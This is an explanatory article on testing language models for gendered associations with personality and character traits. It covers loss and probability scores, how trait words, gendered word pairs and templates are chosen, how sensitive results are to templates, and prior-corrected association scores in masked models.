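# Testing language models for gendered personality and character traits with likelihood and loss differences

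## What these tests measure and the ideas they rest on

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It learns these probabilities from very large collections of human writing, and researchers use them to test whether the model links personality and character traits with men, women or people of other genders. The simplest test uses two sentences that differ only in a gendered word, meaning a word that marks the gender of the person described, such as "he is compassionate" and "she is compassionate". The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it for an opinion about men or women. If "she is compassionate" is more probable, and the same happens across many sentences and many words for the same trait, the researcher has some evidence that the model associates the trait with women. Other factors can also make a sentence more probable. For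 example, the training text may contain "he" more often than "she", whatever words follow.

### Probability, tokens and loss

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Their imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Models that work this way, from left to right, are called generative models (or autoregressive models) and include GPT, Claude and Llama.

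Masked models instead learn to fill in hidden words in a sentence, using the text on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known model of this type, and RoBERTa is a later relative. Masked models do not write text, and engineers mostly use them to sort it, for instance by topic or by whether a review is favourable.

A masked model can use the words to the right of the gap in "___ is compassionate" to fill it, so the probabilities of "he" and "she" can depend directly on the trait. In a generative model, the probability of "he" at the start of the sentence cannot depend on "compassionate", which comes later. Any link between the two has to appear in the probability of "compassionate" after "he is" or "she is". Researchers therefore usually score the whole sentence for generative models.

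Both types of model read and predict tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model with a fixed list of whole words would have no entry for a word outside the list. Current models avoid this by using pieces, as lecture slides from the University of Washington explain. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rarer words stay split into several. When a gendered word or a trait word is split, researchers have to combine the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of the word, which complicates testing unusual words.

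Probabilities of whole sentences are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurs. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. A lower loss means that the model gave the text a higher probability. Because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, its loss is the sum of its token losses. Researchers often divide this sum by the number of tokens to get an average. The following numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

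| | First word | "is" | "compassionate" | Whole sentence | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is compassionate", probability | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.000016 | |
| "He is compassionate", loss | 2.53 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 11.04 | 3.68 |
| "She is compassionate", probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.000020 | |
| "She is compassionate", loss | 3.00 | 1.61 | 6.21 | 10.82 | 3.61 |

The loss difference, masculine version minus feminine version, is 3.68 − 3.61 = 0.07 per token, so the feminine sentence is slightly more likely. Although "she" is a less likely opening than "he", "compassionate" is twice as probable after "she is" as after "he is", which more than offsets the difference.

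Developers train the model by adjusting it step by step to lower this same loss, averaged over real text. The calculation at each position uses the actual preceding words, not the words the model would have written. A researcher can therefore compute a loss for any sentence, including one the model would almost never produce.

Training on real text also introduces gender associations into a model's probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may come to associate professors only with male pronouns, even if nobody intended it. After this first phase of training, in which it only predicts text, the model is called a base model. Developers commonly train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model, and then on people's judgements about which of two responses is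 better. This further training changes the probabilities, so a base model's score may not hold for a chatbot built from it.

### Personality and character dimensions

The traits in these tests come from psychology, mostly from the lexical approach. Researchers collect words that describe people and ask participants how well each word fits them. They then apply factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups words whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group is a trait dimension, and each adjective in it, such as "kind", is a trait word.

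The best-known result is the Big Five. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a study of hiring recommendations by language models, lists the five traits as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. "Curious" describes openness, "thorough" conscientiousness, "talkative" extraversion and "kind" agreeableness. Many researchers replace neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, which covers words such as "calm" and "relaxed". The direction of the scale matters when comparing studies, because a link between women and neuroticism amounts to a link between men and emotional stability.

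The main dimensions of character are less settled. McGrath and Brown (2020), in *Using the VIA Classification to Advance a Psychological Science of Virtue*, describe several attempts to find the main virtues from data. In one, published in 2000, Cawley, Martin and Johnson took from the dictionary 140 English terms for what a person "ought" to be or do. Students rated themselves on these terms, and factor analysis suggested four dimensions: empathy (for example, "compassionate"), order ("careful", "disciplined"), resourcefulness ("confident", "persistent") and serenity ("patient", "forgiving").

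Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions. One that began with 153 Dutch terms for moral traits found two clusters, sociability and ambition. Research with a questionnaire on 24 character strengths has repeatedly produced three factors, called caring, self-control and inquisitiveness, which McGrath and Brown match with empathy, order and resourcefulness. Serenity has no counterpart, and they attribute its appearance to the decision to collect words for anything a person ought to be, whether or not the trait also benefits others. The four dimensions are a reasonable way to group English virtue words, but not the only one. Because these words are all approving by design, a test that uses only them cannot distinguish a link between women and empathy from a link between women and approving words in general.

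*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) combines the two systems into nine dimensions for testing language models (MLMs are masked language models).

### Association, personality and treatment

An association between a trait and a gender is a pattern in a model's probabilities. Readers can easily mistake it for the model's own personality or for unequal treatment of people.

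Researchers who study a model's own personality look at how it behaves. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a trait using a measure of prompt-response pairs, such as the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully. They say the model has the trait consistently if its score varies little between samples. This definition doesn't compare genders, so a chatbot could be very agreeable by such a measure even if its probabilities linked agreeableness equally with men and women.

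The same questionnaire can nevertheless be used for both ideas. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) assesses the personality of BERT and GPT-2, an early generative model, with items such as "I ___ have excellent ideas". In this form the answers are supposed to describe the model. The paper then replaces "I" with a name, as in "David ___ has excellent ideas", using the 20 most common male and 20 most common female names in the United States over the past hundred years. Female names had higher mean scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability in both models. This second result is about gender associations, but only the subject of the sentence has changed, so a reader who sees "personality scores of BERT" has to check which version produced them.

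Unequal treatment concerns what happens to people. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, a model reads a job advertisement and recommends one of two equally qualified candidates, a man or a woman, and someone could lose an interview because of its choice. An association measured by loss doesn't guarantee unequal decisions like these. A model may well give "she is compassionate" a lower loss than "he is compassionate" and still recommend men and women equally often, or show no difference in loss and still recommend one more often.

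Some recent experiments deliberately combine these elements. The hiring study also prompted its models with ten trait descriptions, one for the high and one for the low end of each Big Five dimension, to see how an assigned personality affects the recommendation. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) examined stories that models wrote under personas with a given gender and personality. Several traits, including agreeableness and psychopathy, shifted the stories' gender stereotyping more than the gender label did. These effects went in the same direction for male and female personas but were larger for male ones. This is good evidence that an assigned personality changes how gendered a model's writing is, but we can infer little from it about the probabilities of a base model with no persona, which a likelihood test usually examines.

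### From word embeddings to trait words

Researchers were looking for stereotypes in word embeddings before BERT existed. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and words with similar uses lie close together. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs of gendered words to find the part of this vector space that encodes gender. A year later Caliskan and colleagues published the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two groups of words, such as male and female names, lie to two sets of attributes, such as career and family. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, summarise both studies and also measure bias in text generated by a language model. For each word, they divided how often it occurs near female words by how often it occurs near male words, then took the logarithm. A score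 of zero means that the word occurs equally often near both. Later tests use similar log ratios.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) was an early study in this area to use adjectives that describe people. It compared people's ratings of 230 adjectives for gender stereotypes, collected in 1977 and again in 1990, with the positions of the same words in embeddings of American English from the matching decades, and found a significant correlation both times. The adjectives closest to women in the embeddings changed over the century. "Charming", "placid" and "delicate" headed the list for 1910, while "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" were among the top ten for 1990.

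For occupations, Garg and colleagues could separate stereotypes from employment patterns, because census data show how many women work in each job. When they put the census shares and people's stereotype ratings into one regression, the ratings still predicted the embedding scores and the census shares no longer did. The embeddings were therefore closer to people's beliefs about jobs than to the share of women in them. This separation is much harder for traits such as compassion, because there is no comparable census data.

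Agarwal, Durupınar and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embeddings (Also) Encode Human Personality Stereotypes*, extended the approach to the Big Five. They asked people to judge a hypothetical person's personality given only an occupation, a nationality or a common noun. The judgements contained many significant stereotypes, which correlated with associations in the embeddings.

BERT and similar models posed a new problem because they give a word a different vector in every sentence. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, tried the Word Embedding Association Test on BERT and found no significant association in any of five categories. They then had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a programmer", the task it was trained to do. With this method, they found significant associations in all five categories, including between men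 and careers and between women and family.

Occupations became the usual subject of such gap-filling tests, but Kurita and colleagues had already included traits in their 2019 study. They put 234 positive and 292 negative adjectives in the frame "he is ..." or "she is ..." and corrected for how probable each pronoun was in the frame to begin with. After the correction, 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative ones leaned male, compared with 88.5% of the job titles of well-paid public employees. The similar rates for positive and negative traits look more like a general tilt towards "he" than a set of stereotypes about who is kind and who is cruel. These percentages also don't show how far each word leans. Shrestha and colleagues later sorted the words into psychological dimensions and examined the size of the difference in each.

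### Why traits matter in practice

Psychologists and employers already use language models to judge what people are like. Shrestha and colleagues cite studies that use models to estimate personality and character from social media posts, and others that use them to infer personal attributes from job applications, résumés, interviews and staff surveys. Such a system might score an applicant for conscientiousness or empathy. If the underlying model associates empathy with women, mentioning a women's football team in an application could raise or lower the empathy score without any difference in what the applicant has done. A likelihood test on the underlying model is not enough on its own to establish whether this happens in a particular system.

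Traits are also harder to check than occupations. An employer can look up whether a candidate has worked as a nurse, but there is no public record to check an inferred emotional stability score against, and the candidate may never learn that the score exists.

The disciplines also disagree on whether to call a gender difference bias. Computer scientists generally treat unequal ratings of men and women as bias, but Shrestha and colleagues point out that psychologists observe differences between the genders without necessarily calling them that. In questionnaires, women on average describe themselves as somewhat more agreeable than men do, so a model that links agreeableness with women could be reproducing a stereotype, a pattern in how people describe themselves, or both.

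## Choosing the trait words, gendered words and sentences

Before computing any probability, a researcher has to choose the traits to test, the words that stand for men and women, and the sentences that combine them. Shrestha and colleagues list all their choices. When they repeated part of their analysis with different ones, some results changed a great deal.

### Trait words

The study uses 47 adjectives for the four character dimensions, taken from the work of Cawley, Martin and Johnson. Its 35 adjectives for the Big Five come from a list of personality markers that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published in 1992. All of these adjectives describe the positive end of a dimension. The researchers used negative words such as "selfish" only in a separate check.

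| Dimension | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 13 | compassionate, courteous, sensitive, liberal |
| Order | 17 | careful, tidy, clean, conservative |
| Resourcefulness | 10 | confident, persistent, intelligent |
| Serenity | 7 | patient, forgiving, meek |
| Extraversion | 7 | talkative, bold, assertive |
| Agreeableness | 7 | kind, warm, cooperative |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | thorough, practical, thrifty |
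| Emotional stability | 7 | calm, stable, unemotional, not envious |
| Openness | 7 | curious, creative, intelligent |

People filling in a character questionnaire can see from the other items that "liberal" probably means generous or tolerant, but a model processing "my father is liberal" has no such context, and the political meaning is at least as likely. "Conservative", which is listed under order, has the same problem. In the check with negative words, the researchers used the two as opposites, so "conservative" counts as a virtue under order and as the lack of one under empathy.

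Shrestha and colleagues point out that "clean" can refer to physical cleanliness. "Concerned" is on the empathy list but often just means "worried". They report that "She is a concerned person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 13.8 in BERT-large, compared with 1.8 for "She is a considerate person". (Pseudo-perplexity measures how unexpected a sentence is for a masked model.) The phrases "at ease" and "not envious" hardly fit some of the sentences, as in "my father is a not envious person".

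The assignment of words to dimensions causes other difficulties. "Intelligent" appears under both resourcefulness and openness, so the scores for these two are not fully independent. "Unemotional" counts towards emotional stability, although a person can show strong feelings and still cope well with stress. It is also the opposite of "emotional", an old stereotype about women. If a model linked only this word with men, and linked "calm" and "relaxed" equally with men and women, its emotional stability score would still shift towards men.

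One word can matter this much because the lists are short. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) examined how list length affects a test of occupations. In the test, models read a sentence such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and judge whether "The man bought a bagel" follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer is neither. The researchers repeated the test 100 times, each time with a random tenth of the 164 occupations. The scores of three of the models overlapped so much that their order could change from one sample to the next. Larger samples gave steadier scores. A tenth of that list is about 16 words, and only one of the nine trait dimensions has more.

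### Gendered words

Shrestha and colleagues adapted the 94 pairs of gendered words from Kaneko and Bollegala's *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (2021), whose lists came from a 2018 study by Zhao and colleagues. The original lists contained 223 words for each gender, according to *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019).

Kaneko and Bollegala used the word lists to find sentences about women and men in a news corpus, because they wanted to remove gender from a model's representation of words such as "doctor" while keeping it in words such as "she". For this purpose, a word only has to be feminine or masculine by definition, but in a trait test the two words of a pair should also be alike in every other respect.

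Many of the pairs meet this condition reasonably well, including father and mother, nephew and niece, and waiter and waitress. Others are poor matches. A governor runs a state and a governess teaches children in a private home, so a stronger link between "assertive" and "governor" may reflect the political role more than gender. Other poor matches are "bachelor" with "maiden", "stud" with "minx", "tailor" with "seamstress" and "baritone" with "mezzo". "Ballet dancer", the masculine partner of "ballerina", can also describe a woman. "Lady" appears several times with different partners, including "mentleman", evidently a misspelling of "gentleman". Researchers can correct for how common each word is, but that does not remove differences in meaning.

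The study uses only five neo-pronouns for other genders: "co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze". Comparisons with men or women are therefore between these few rare pronouns and a long list of mostly nouns.

Research on word embeddings had already shown that the choice of gendered pair can decide whether a word leans male or female. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions with ten pairs. On one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". On the most stable measures, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. They also tested words from a 1974 psychological inventory of traits considered desirable in women or in men. "Compassionate" is one of the feminine traits, but on one measure it leaned male with "woman" and "man", while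 "compassionately" leaned female.

### Templates

A template is a sentence frame with slots for a gendered word and a trait word. Shrestha and colleagues based theirs on sentences from Wikipedia and a corpus of books, both part of BERT's training data, and on others suggested by GPT-4. They kept sentences of up to 15 words in which "she" or "he" came before a character word. They used software that labels parts of speech to find recurring patterns, and reviewed these by hand. They repeated the process for sentences containing the word "personality", to make clear that a word such as "clean" refers to character.

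This produced six templates. Filled in with "kind", they read:

- My father is a kind person.
- My mother is kind.
- My father possesses a kind personality.
- She is known for her kind personality.
- People admire him because of his kind personality.
- The woman's kind personality is valued at her work.

Most nouns need "the" or a possessive such as "my" or "your". For each gender, the researchers chose the option with the lowest pseudo-perplexity under the tested model. If the choices differed, as in "my father" and "your mother", they added "your father" and "my mother" so that both genders had the same options. This avoids awkward sentences and an arbitrary choice, but it means the study's seven models were not tested on exactly the same text.

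The procedure makes common patterns more likely to be included than inventing sentences alone would, although the last step still depends on judgement. The researchers also changed past-tense sentences to the present tense because people's traits may change over time.

### Two checks on BERT-large

Shrestha and colleagues tested how their choices of templates and gendered words affected the bias scores of BERT-large. They analysed the two templates without the word "personality" separately from the four with it. In a separate check, they replaced the 94 gendered pairs with seven common ones, such as daughter and son. The table shows the resulting scores. A positive score means that the trait words raise the log probability of masculine words more than that of feminine words.

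| Dimension | Without "personality" | With "personality" | All templates, 94 pairs | All templates, 7 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Order | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Resourcefulness | 2.06 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion | 1.60 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 1.74 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
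| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The choice of templates greatly affects the scores. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2.49 means that empathy words raise the probability of masculine words about twelve times as much as that of feminine words, while a score of 0.07 corresponds to a factor of 1.07. With the four "personality" templates alone, the researchers would have concluded that BERT-large has no gender bias in any of the nine dimensions.

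The combined score for empathy also depends on how many templates of each type the study includes. A plain average over the six templates is (2 × 2.49 + 4 × 0.07) / 6 = 0.88, which is fairly close to the reported 0.99. If four templates omitted "personality" and two included it, the same calculation would give 1.68 for the same model.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the templates with "personality" make the test less able to detect bias. But if "personality" rules out the other meanings of words like "clean" and "liberal", the low scores could be more accurate, and the high scores could partly reflect associations that have nothing to do with character. The check cannot show which interpretation is right, because the templates differ in more than one word. Three of the four with "personality" also contain a second gendered word ("her" or "his"), which the researchers had to hide from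 the model, and two of them express praise. A cleaner comparison would use pairs such as "my father is kind" and "my father has a kind personality".

The gendered words matter less, but still a good deal. With seven pairs instead of 94, the average score over the nine dimensions falls from 0.70 to 0.28. The ranking of the dimensions also changes, with emotional stability dropping from first place to sixth and order moving into first. But every score still points towards men, and the effect sizes (the share of the variation in scores that gender explains) stay about the same or rise slightly. The researchers therefore call their method only slightly sensitive to the gendered words, which is fair for the effect sizes but understates the change in the scores.

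### Evidence from other template tests

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, ran an experiment that is very close to these trait tests. They started with the frame that Kurita and colleagues had used for positive and negative traits, in which a person "is" something, and reworded it in four ways. They tested the base version of RoBERTa, applied Kurita and colleagues' correction and counted how many traits leaned male. Three of the five frames gave these results:

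| Frame | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "was" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "can be described as" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing the tense of the sentences was enough to make a model that had seemed to link most traits with women seem to link most of them with men. Shrestha and colleagues made this kind of change when they put their sentences into the present tense.

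However, positive and negative traits moved together. The frame seems to have shifted nearly all words in one direction, so comparisons between traits may be more stable than the overall level. As in the original study, the percentages don't show how far each word leans, so small shifts can look large.

The frames arguably differ slightly in meaning. "My grandfather was kind" may be about someone who has died, and the rewording "is prone to being" suits faults better than virtues. Seshadri and colleagues had experts in language processing review the rewordings but did not require exact equivalence. Some of the change may therefore be a reasonable response to a different meaning, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to draw general conclusions about the model from a single frame.

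They found similar problems in three other tasks. In sentiment analysis, which is judging whether a text is positive or negative, 13 of 40 reworded templates changed the verdict on gender bias, most of them from a significant difference to none. Selvam and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. In the bagel test, they added "not" to the verb in both sentences, which should not affect any link between doctors and men. One model's share of correct answers fell from 41.64% to 13.40%, and it scored below a model it had clearly outscored before.

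In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) extended these findings to generative models. They measured which pronouns six instruction-tuned models used for people with certain physical attributes. Mentioning gender in the prompt, or phrasing it as an instruction, made "they" more likely and "he" less likely in all six. When they made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the results shifted and sometimes reversed. Naming the subject of a test can therefore change its outcome, which may also partly explain the effect of the word "personality". Gao and Kreiss recommend using varied prompts and reporting the range of results. They also found that probabilities changed less between prompts than the models' choices of pronoun did, which is a point in favour of likelihood tests.

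The rest of the sentence can also affect the result. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, had GPT-2 XL complete a sentence in which a chef mentions that a recipe "was crafted by" him or her. The relative probability of "him" fell from 0.47 to 0.35 when "someone" replaced "the chef", perhaps because "recipe" then had more influence. Similarly, "work" in the sixth trait template could affect the gender score regardless of the trait.

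Another choice is whether to ask the model about one person or two. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models either a yes-or-no question about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary, or to choose between Mary and James. In one set of scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B showed practically no gender preference when asked about one person at a time, but favoured women by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it had to choose. A likelihood test that scores "he" and "she" sentences separately could miss such a preference.

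Some findings hold up better when prompts are reworded. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), five equivalent wordings changed the bias scores of eight models by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed mostly the same. Some of the instability came from the randomness of generated answers. Repeating the same prompt three times changed 6.3% of the outcomes, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. A likelihood test largely avoids this randomness because it reads the probabilities directly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared templates with more natural paraphrases in a test of models' internal representations. For gender in one model, the measured separation between the groups fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested geographic bias and found no sign that two current models were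 less biased only under the original wording, although one of them refused to answer much more often under some of the new wordings.

A single bias score from a template test is therefore best treated as a result for one model and one set of sentences. The score of 0.99 for empathy in BERT-large is weak evidence about the size of the association, because the same model gives scores from 0.07 to 2.49 with other reasonable templates. It is somewhat better evidence about the direction, since most of the scores in both checks are positive. Differences between models or traits are more trustworthy if they appear with several wordings.

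Shrestha and colleagues partly address the problem by treating the six templates statistically as a sample from many possible ones. They allow overall scores to vary between templates but assume that the difference between men and women is the same in each. Their check suggests this assumption is wrong, at least for BERT-large.

### Sentences written by people

Instead of using trait lists, researchers can also have people write sentences that express a stereotype. To build the GEST dataset, presented in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) defined 16 stereotypes with gender experts, including that women are empathetic and caring and that men are rational. Five professional translators then wrote English sentences for each stereotype, such as "I am emotional", without revealing the speaker's gender. Members of the research team judged whether each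 sentence sounded male or female without knowing its intended stereotype. They then judged whether it fitted that stereotype. The final dataset contains 3,565 sentences.

To test a language model, the researchers put each sentence in quotation marks and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she", or "man" and "woman", as the speaker. They still need a frame around the quotation, but results from their four frames agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.87. This means that mostly the same stereotypes were more masculine or feminine relative to the others in each frame, though the scores could still be higher overall in some frames.

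Written sentences are more varied than filled-in templates, and a whole sentence usually makes clear which meaning of a word the writer intended. But the translators knew which stereotype they were meant to express, so the material can only cover associations the researchers already expected. A sentence about caring for a sick relative may also refer to family, illness and housework, and a difference in probability could come from any of these. Trait lists can include words for which nobody expects a gender difference, and they let researchers compare the results with psychological research on the same dimensions.

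## Scoring a masked model: probability corrected for a prior

A masked model's raw probabilities for "he" and "she" in "___ is compassionate" partly reflect how common each pronoun is in the training text. To correct for this, Kurita and colleagues measure how much the trait word changes the probability of each gendered word. Shrestha and colleagues use the same score.

### The association score step by step

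Shrestha and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "The lady is known for her empathy".

1. The researcher hides "lady" and "her", which leaves "The ___ is known for ___ empathy", and reads the probability of "lady" in the first gap.
2. The researcher also hides "empathy", which leaves "The ___ is known for ___ ___", and reads the probability of "lady" in the first gap again. This is the prior.
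3. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the prior is the association score of "lady". It is positive if "empathy" makes "lady" more probable.
4. The researcher does the same for a masculine partner such as "gentleman" and subtracts the feminine score from the masculine one. A positive difference points towards men.

If "her" stayed visible, it would reveal the gender, and feminine words would fit the first gap far better than masculine ones whatever the trait. Dividing by the prior would remove some of this effect, because the prior would reflect the same clue. But the masculine version would contain "his", so the researcher would be comparing probabilities from two different sentences. With the pronoun hidden, the researcher can compare "lady" and "gentleman" in the same gap of the same sentence.

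### How the correction can reverse the result

In the following invented example, the raw probabilities favour "he" but the corrected score points towards women.

| | "he" | "she" | Masculine minus feminine, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the trait word visible | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.29 |
| Prior (trait word hidden) | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.92 |
| Association score | −0.22 | +0.41 | −0.63 |

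"He" is still the more probable word once the trait is visible, but the trait has lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.40 and raised that of "she" from 0.20 to 0.30. The raw figure of +0.29 is the better guide to which pronoun the model would put in the gap, while the corrected figure of −0.63 shows which way the trait word shifts the probabilities.

The corrected difference is also a change in log-odds. Before the trait word appears, the odds of "he" against "she" are 0.50 to 0.20, or 2.5 to 1. Afterwards they are 0.40 to 0.30, or about 1.33 to 1. In general:

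log(p_he / prior_he) − log(p_she / prior_she) = log(p_he / p_she) − log(prior_he / prior_she)

The right-hand side is the log-odds with the trait visible minus the log-odds with it hidden, here 0.29 − 0.92 = −0.63.

The prior does not affect comparisons between traits, as long as the sentence with both words hidden is the same for each. If another trait had a raw log ratio of +0.60, its corrected score would be −0.32. The gap between the two traits would be 0.31 with or without the correction. The prior only determines where zero lies, and therefore whether a trait counts as leaning male or female. A misplaced zero could be one reason all nine dimensions leaned towards men in BERT-large.

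Some researchers leave out the prior. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, put 60 occupations into 51 sentences and, for each occupation, average the base-2 logarithm of the masculine probability divided by the feminine one. The model's score is the mean of the absolute values of these averages. ALBERT-large, a compact relative of BERT, scored 0.25 for "he" and "she" but 2.26 for "his" and "her", which corresponds to factors of about 1.2 and 4.8. The occupations were the same, so much of the second score may come from a general preference for "his" in those sentences. Without a prior, a model that makes "he" twice as probable as "she" for every occupation gets the same score as one that makes "he" twice as probable for engineers and "she" twice as probable for nurses.

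### Pointwise mutual information

The association score is a version of an older statistic, pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(gender, trait) = log [ p(gender, trait) / (p(gender) × p(trait)) ]

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) applies it to the words that models generate about politicians. "Pregnant" should have a high value for women, while "successful" should have a value close to zero for every gender in an unbiased world. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) measures bias in text as the difference between two such values, and shows that this difference is approximately the logarithm of an odds ratio. Kurita and colleagues' score has the same form, but its probabilities come from a model and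 apply to one template.

Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, as Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, point out:

log [ p(gender | trait) / p(gender) ] = log [ p(trait | gender) / p(trait) ]

Subtracting the feminine version from the masculine one removes p(trait). In the invented example, the difference is −0.63, which is the logarithm of 0.53, so the trait word should be about 0.53 times as probable after "he" as after "she". A researcher could get the same result without a prior by hiding the trait word instead and comparing its probability in the two sentences.

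This would work if all the model's probabilities came from a single distribution over sentences, but in masked models they generally don't. Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting. In a language with two words and two-word sentences, the probabilities of the four possible sentences add up to one, so three numbers determine the distribution. A masked model gives a separate probability for each combination of gap and visible neighbour, which makes four numbers. Training doesn't force these four to agree, and in a real language the number of surplus probabilities is enormous.

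Young and colleagues measured the disagreement in RoBERTa using 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in the same sentence. Eight conditional probabilities connect the words in each set, and any seven of them determine the eighth. They compared the calculated eighth probability with the one the model gave. The logarithms differed by 0.84 in the base model and 0.79 in the large one, so one probability was typically more than twice the other.

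Comparing two traits in a gender test uses the same calculation, with genders in place of colours and traits in place of animals. A discrepancy of 0.8 is larger than the average score of 0.70 that Shrestha and colleagues found for BERT-large across the nine dimensions. Their scores average over thousands of sentences, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Young and colleagues tested neighbouring words in web text, so the discrepancy in trait templates could be smaller or larger. Wagner and colleagues also found inconsistent probabilities in every model they examined, though larger masked models tended to be more consistent.

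### Why the prior is imperfect

The prior is meant to measure how probable a gendered word is when nothing is known about the trait. In practice, it is roughly an average over all the words that could fill the trait gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns them. For example, "The ___ is known for ___ ___" might continue with "her beauty" or "his courage". If the model assigns "beauty" a high probability, the prior for feminine words will be high, and a trait with no link to gender will appear to be associated with men. The prior also includes any effect of the rest of the template, such as the word "work" in the sixth trait template.

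With both words hidden, the subject of "___ is ___" may not be a person, since the sentence could begin with "it" or "this". An adjective that usually describes people then raises the probabilities of both "he" and "she", though not necessarily by the same factor. Any difference between the two factors will appear for "kind" and "cruel" alike, which may partly explain the general tilt towards "he" in Kurita and colleagues' results. A better baseline for one trait might be the average over many other trait words in the same sentence.

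Rare gendered words cause another problem. An increase in probability from 0.000001 to 0.00001 gives an association score of 2.30, the same as an increase from 0.05 to 0.50. Words such as "marchioness" can therefore influence the result as much as "mother", although the model would almost never put them in the gap. This could partly explain why BERT-large's scores fell so much when Shrestha and colleagues used only seven common pairs.

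Finally, the length of a trait phrase is still visible after the phrase is hidden. BERT has one gap for each token, so "not envious" leaves more gaps than "calm". The number of gaps limits what can fill them, and each length can have its own prior. The prior then no longer cancels out when the researcher compares traits of different lengths.

The same problem affects gendered words, because "ballet dancer" needs at least two gaps and "ballerina" may need a different number. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) examined StereoSet, a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, and found that the two alternatives had different numbers of tokens in 808 of 2,106 pairs for BERT and in 597 for RoBERTa. The researcher then has to read the two probabilities from sentences with different numbers of gaps, so the difference is no longer exactly a change in log-odds.

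Kaneko and Bollegala also hid every token in the sentences of another collection, CrowS-Pairs. RoBERTa still gave the stereotypical version the higher score in 65% of the pairs with a stereotype about an advantaged group, such as men, and in 37% of those about a disadvantaged group. With no words visible, these preferences cannot come from the meaning of the sentence. Kaneko and Bollegala attribute them to the higher frequency of words for advantaged groups in the training text. This is a good reason to correct the raw probabilities, even imperfectly.

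### Hiding the trait word instead

In the reverse direction, the researcher supplies the pronoun and compares the probability of "compassionate" in "he is ___" and "she is ___". The trait word is the same in both sentences, so its general frequency largely cancels out. The frequency of the pronouns also has little effect, because the model does not have to predict them. Generative models also predict the trait after the pronoun, which makes the results easier to compare with theirs.

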